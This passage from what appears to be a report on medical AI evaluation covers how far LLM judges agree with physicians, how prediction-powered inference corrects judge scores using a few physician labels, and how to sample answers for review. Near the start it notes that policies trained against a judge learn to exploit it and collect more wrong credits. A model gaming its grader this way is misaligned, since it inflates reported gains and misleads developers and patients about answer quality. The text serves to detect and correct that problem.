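Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, with odds about 2.5 times those for conversations without uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling the information gaps in test conversations. This would suit some tests, but in others the gap is deliberate because a good answer asks for the missing detail. For those tests, a criterion stating what the model should ask would work better. Neither change is likely to remove most disagreement,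 since missing context explained only about 3% of its variance. A model using features such as answer length predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, so a developer can't easily tell in advance which answers need more physicians to grade them.

### Ordinary answers and trained answers

The largest gap in these validation studies is that their agreement scores don't show how a judge performs after a policy has learned to exploit it. Wrong credits can become much more common at that point, as they did with GPT-4o-mini. MedQADE and the French study used answers from models that had not trained against the judges under test, and *JHealthBench-L* used one existing commercial model's answer per case.

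HealthBench's physician verdicts also cover only 34 general criteria. They can't be used to test judges on the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations, where Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 instead of stricter.

Developers can also train a judge on these verdicts, but agreement with the same verdicts is then no longer independent evidence for that judge. Zheng and colleagues trained a judge for *ClinConsensus* partly on them.

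### Correcting a judge with a few physician verdicts

A developer can deal with the first gap by having physicians mark a random sample of the policy's own answers. Marking every answer would be too expensive, but the sample can correct the judge's scores on the rest. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0,

corrected score = judge's average on the unlabelled verdicts + average of (physician − judge) on the sample

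In this invented example, physicians mark 200 criteria for each version of a policy, and the judge alone marks another 5,000:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score on the 5,000 criteria | 45% | 70% |
| Sample: judge credits, physician doesn't | 12 | 34 |
| Sample: physician credits, judge doesn't | 8 | 6 |
| Correction | (8 − 12) ÷ 200 = −2 points | (6 − 34) ÷ 200 = −14 points |
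| Corrected score | 43% | 56% |

The gain shrinks from 25 points to 13. If the developer had labelled only the first version and reused its correction, the gain would have stayed at 25.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected score is right on average for any number of labels, provided that they are a random sample. The number still determines the precision:

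variance = (variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ N) + (variance of physician − judge ÷ n)

N is the number of unlabelled verdicts and n is the number in the sample. The first term is tiny here, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the second. The 13-point gain has a 95% interval of about ±7.6 points. The same 400 physician verdicts without the judge would give ±9.7 points, and matching the narrower interval would take about 660 verdicts. Real intervals would be wider, because this calculation treats verdicts as independent even though several criteria often concern the same answer.

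### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues prove how much any correction of this kind can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, n expert labels are worth at most

n ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels used without a judge. This holds for every method that is right on average and uses random samples of yes-or-no verdicts. The second part of the proof concerns a judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it scores. In that case ρ² can't exceed one half, so each label is worth at most two and the developer still needs at least half as many labels as before.

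The savings are often smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts on it are also right 90% of the time, with the judge wrongly passing as many answers as it wrongly fails. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones is 0.44, so 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give only about as much precision as 250 labels alone. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so it can't reliably pick out the model's failures.

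In tests on multiple-choice questions and general chat, a label combined with a judge's verdicts was worth less than two labels alone, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised that value, but it stayed below two when the judged model was stronger than the judge.

The limit of two may not apply to rubrics, because checking whether an answer contains a fact can be easier than writing a good answer. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. In the invented example, the judge is right on 90% of criteria before training and 80% after, well above the policy's scores of 43% and 56%. The theorem therefore allows larger savings in labels, although each label in the example is worth only about 1.6 labels used without the judge. Training can also reduce the savings, because the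 policy makes fewer mistakes while the judge makes more.

### Which answers physicians should see

To test a gain from training, physicians need to see answers to the same new prompts from the policy before and after training, without knowing which version wrote an answer or how the judges marked it. Having physicians mark the rubric's criteria shows whether the judge applied them correctly. Physicians should also say, without the rubric, which answer they would rather give the patient and what errors they see, because the criteria may miss both. They should be free to abstain, and at least two should mark part of the sample independently so that the developer can measure how often they disagree.

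Physicians also need to check verdicts on which the judges agree. Suppose that an internal grader credits 5,000 criteria, and that a panel of outside judges unanimously accepts 4,500 of these credits and splits on 500. Physicians check 100 from each group:

| Panel's verdict | Credits | Checked | Rejected by physicians | Estimated wrong credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,500 | 100 | 8 | 360 |
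| Split | 500 | 100 | 50 | 250 |

A split verdict is much more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one, but most of the wrongly awarded credits are in the unanimous verdicts, so checking only the split verdicts would have missed them.

The developer can still check a larger share of the split credits than of the unanimous ones, as here, if the calculation weights them accordingly. Each unanimous credit in the sample represents 45 unanimous credits, including itself, and each split credit represents 5. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends this kind of design, with more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also accounts for uneven performance by estimating a judge's error rates separately for different groups of answers.

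Asking more physicians won't settle every case. If half of all physicians would accept an answer and half would reject it, a larger sample measures that split more precisely but doesn't establish a correct verdict. When a gain comes mainly from criteria that divide physicians this way, the developer can report how many more of them would accept the new answers, but can't claim that the old ones were wrong.
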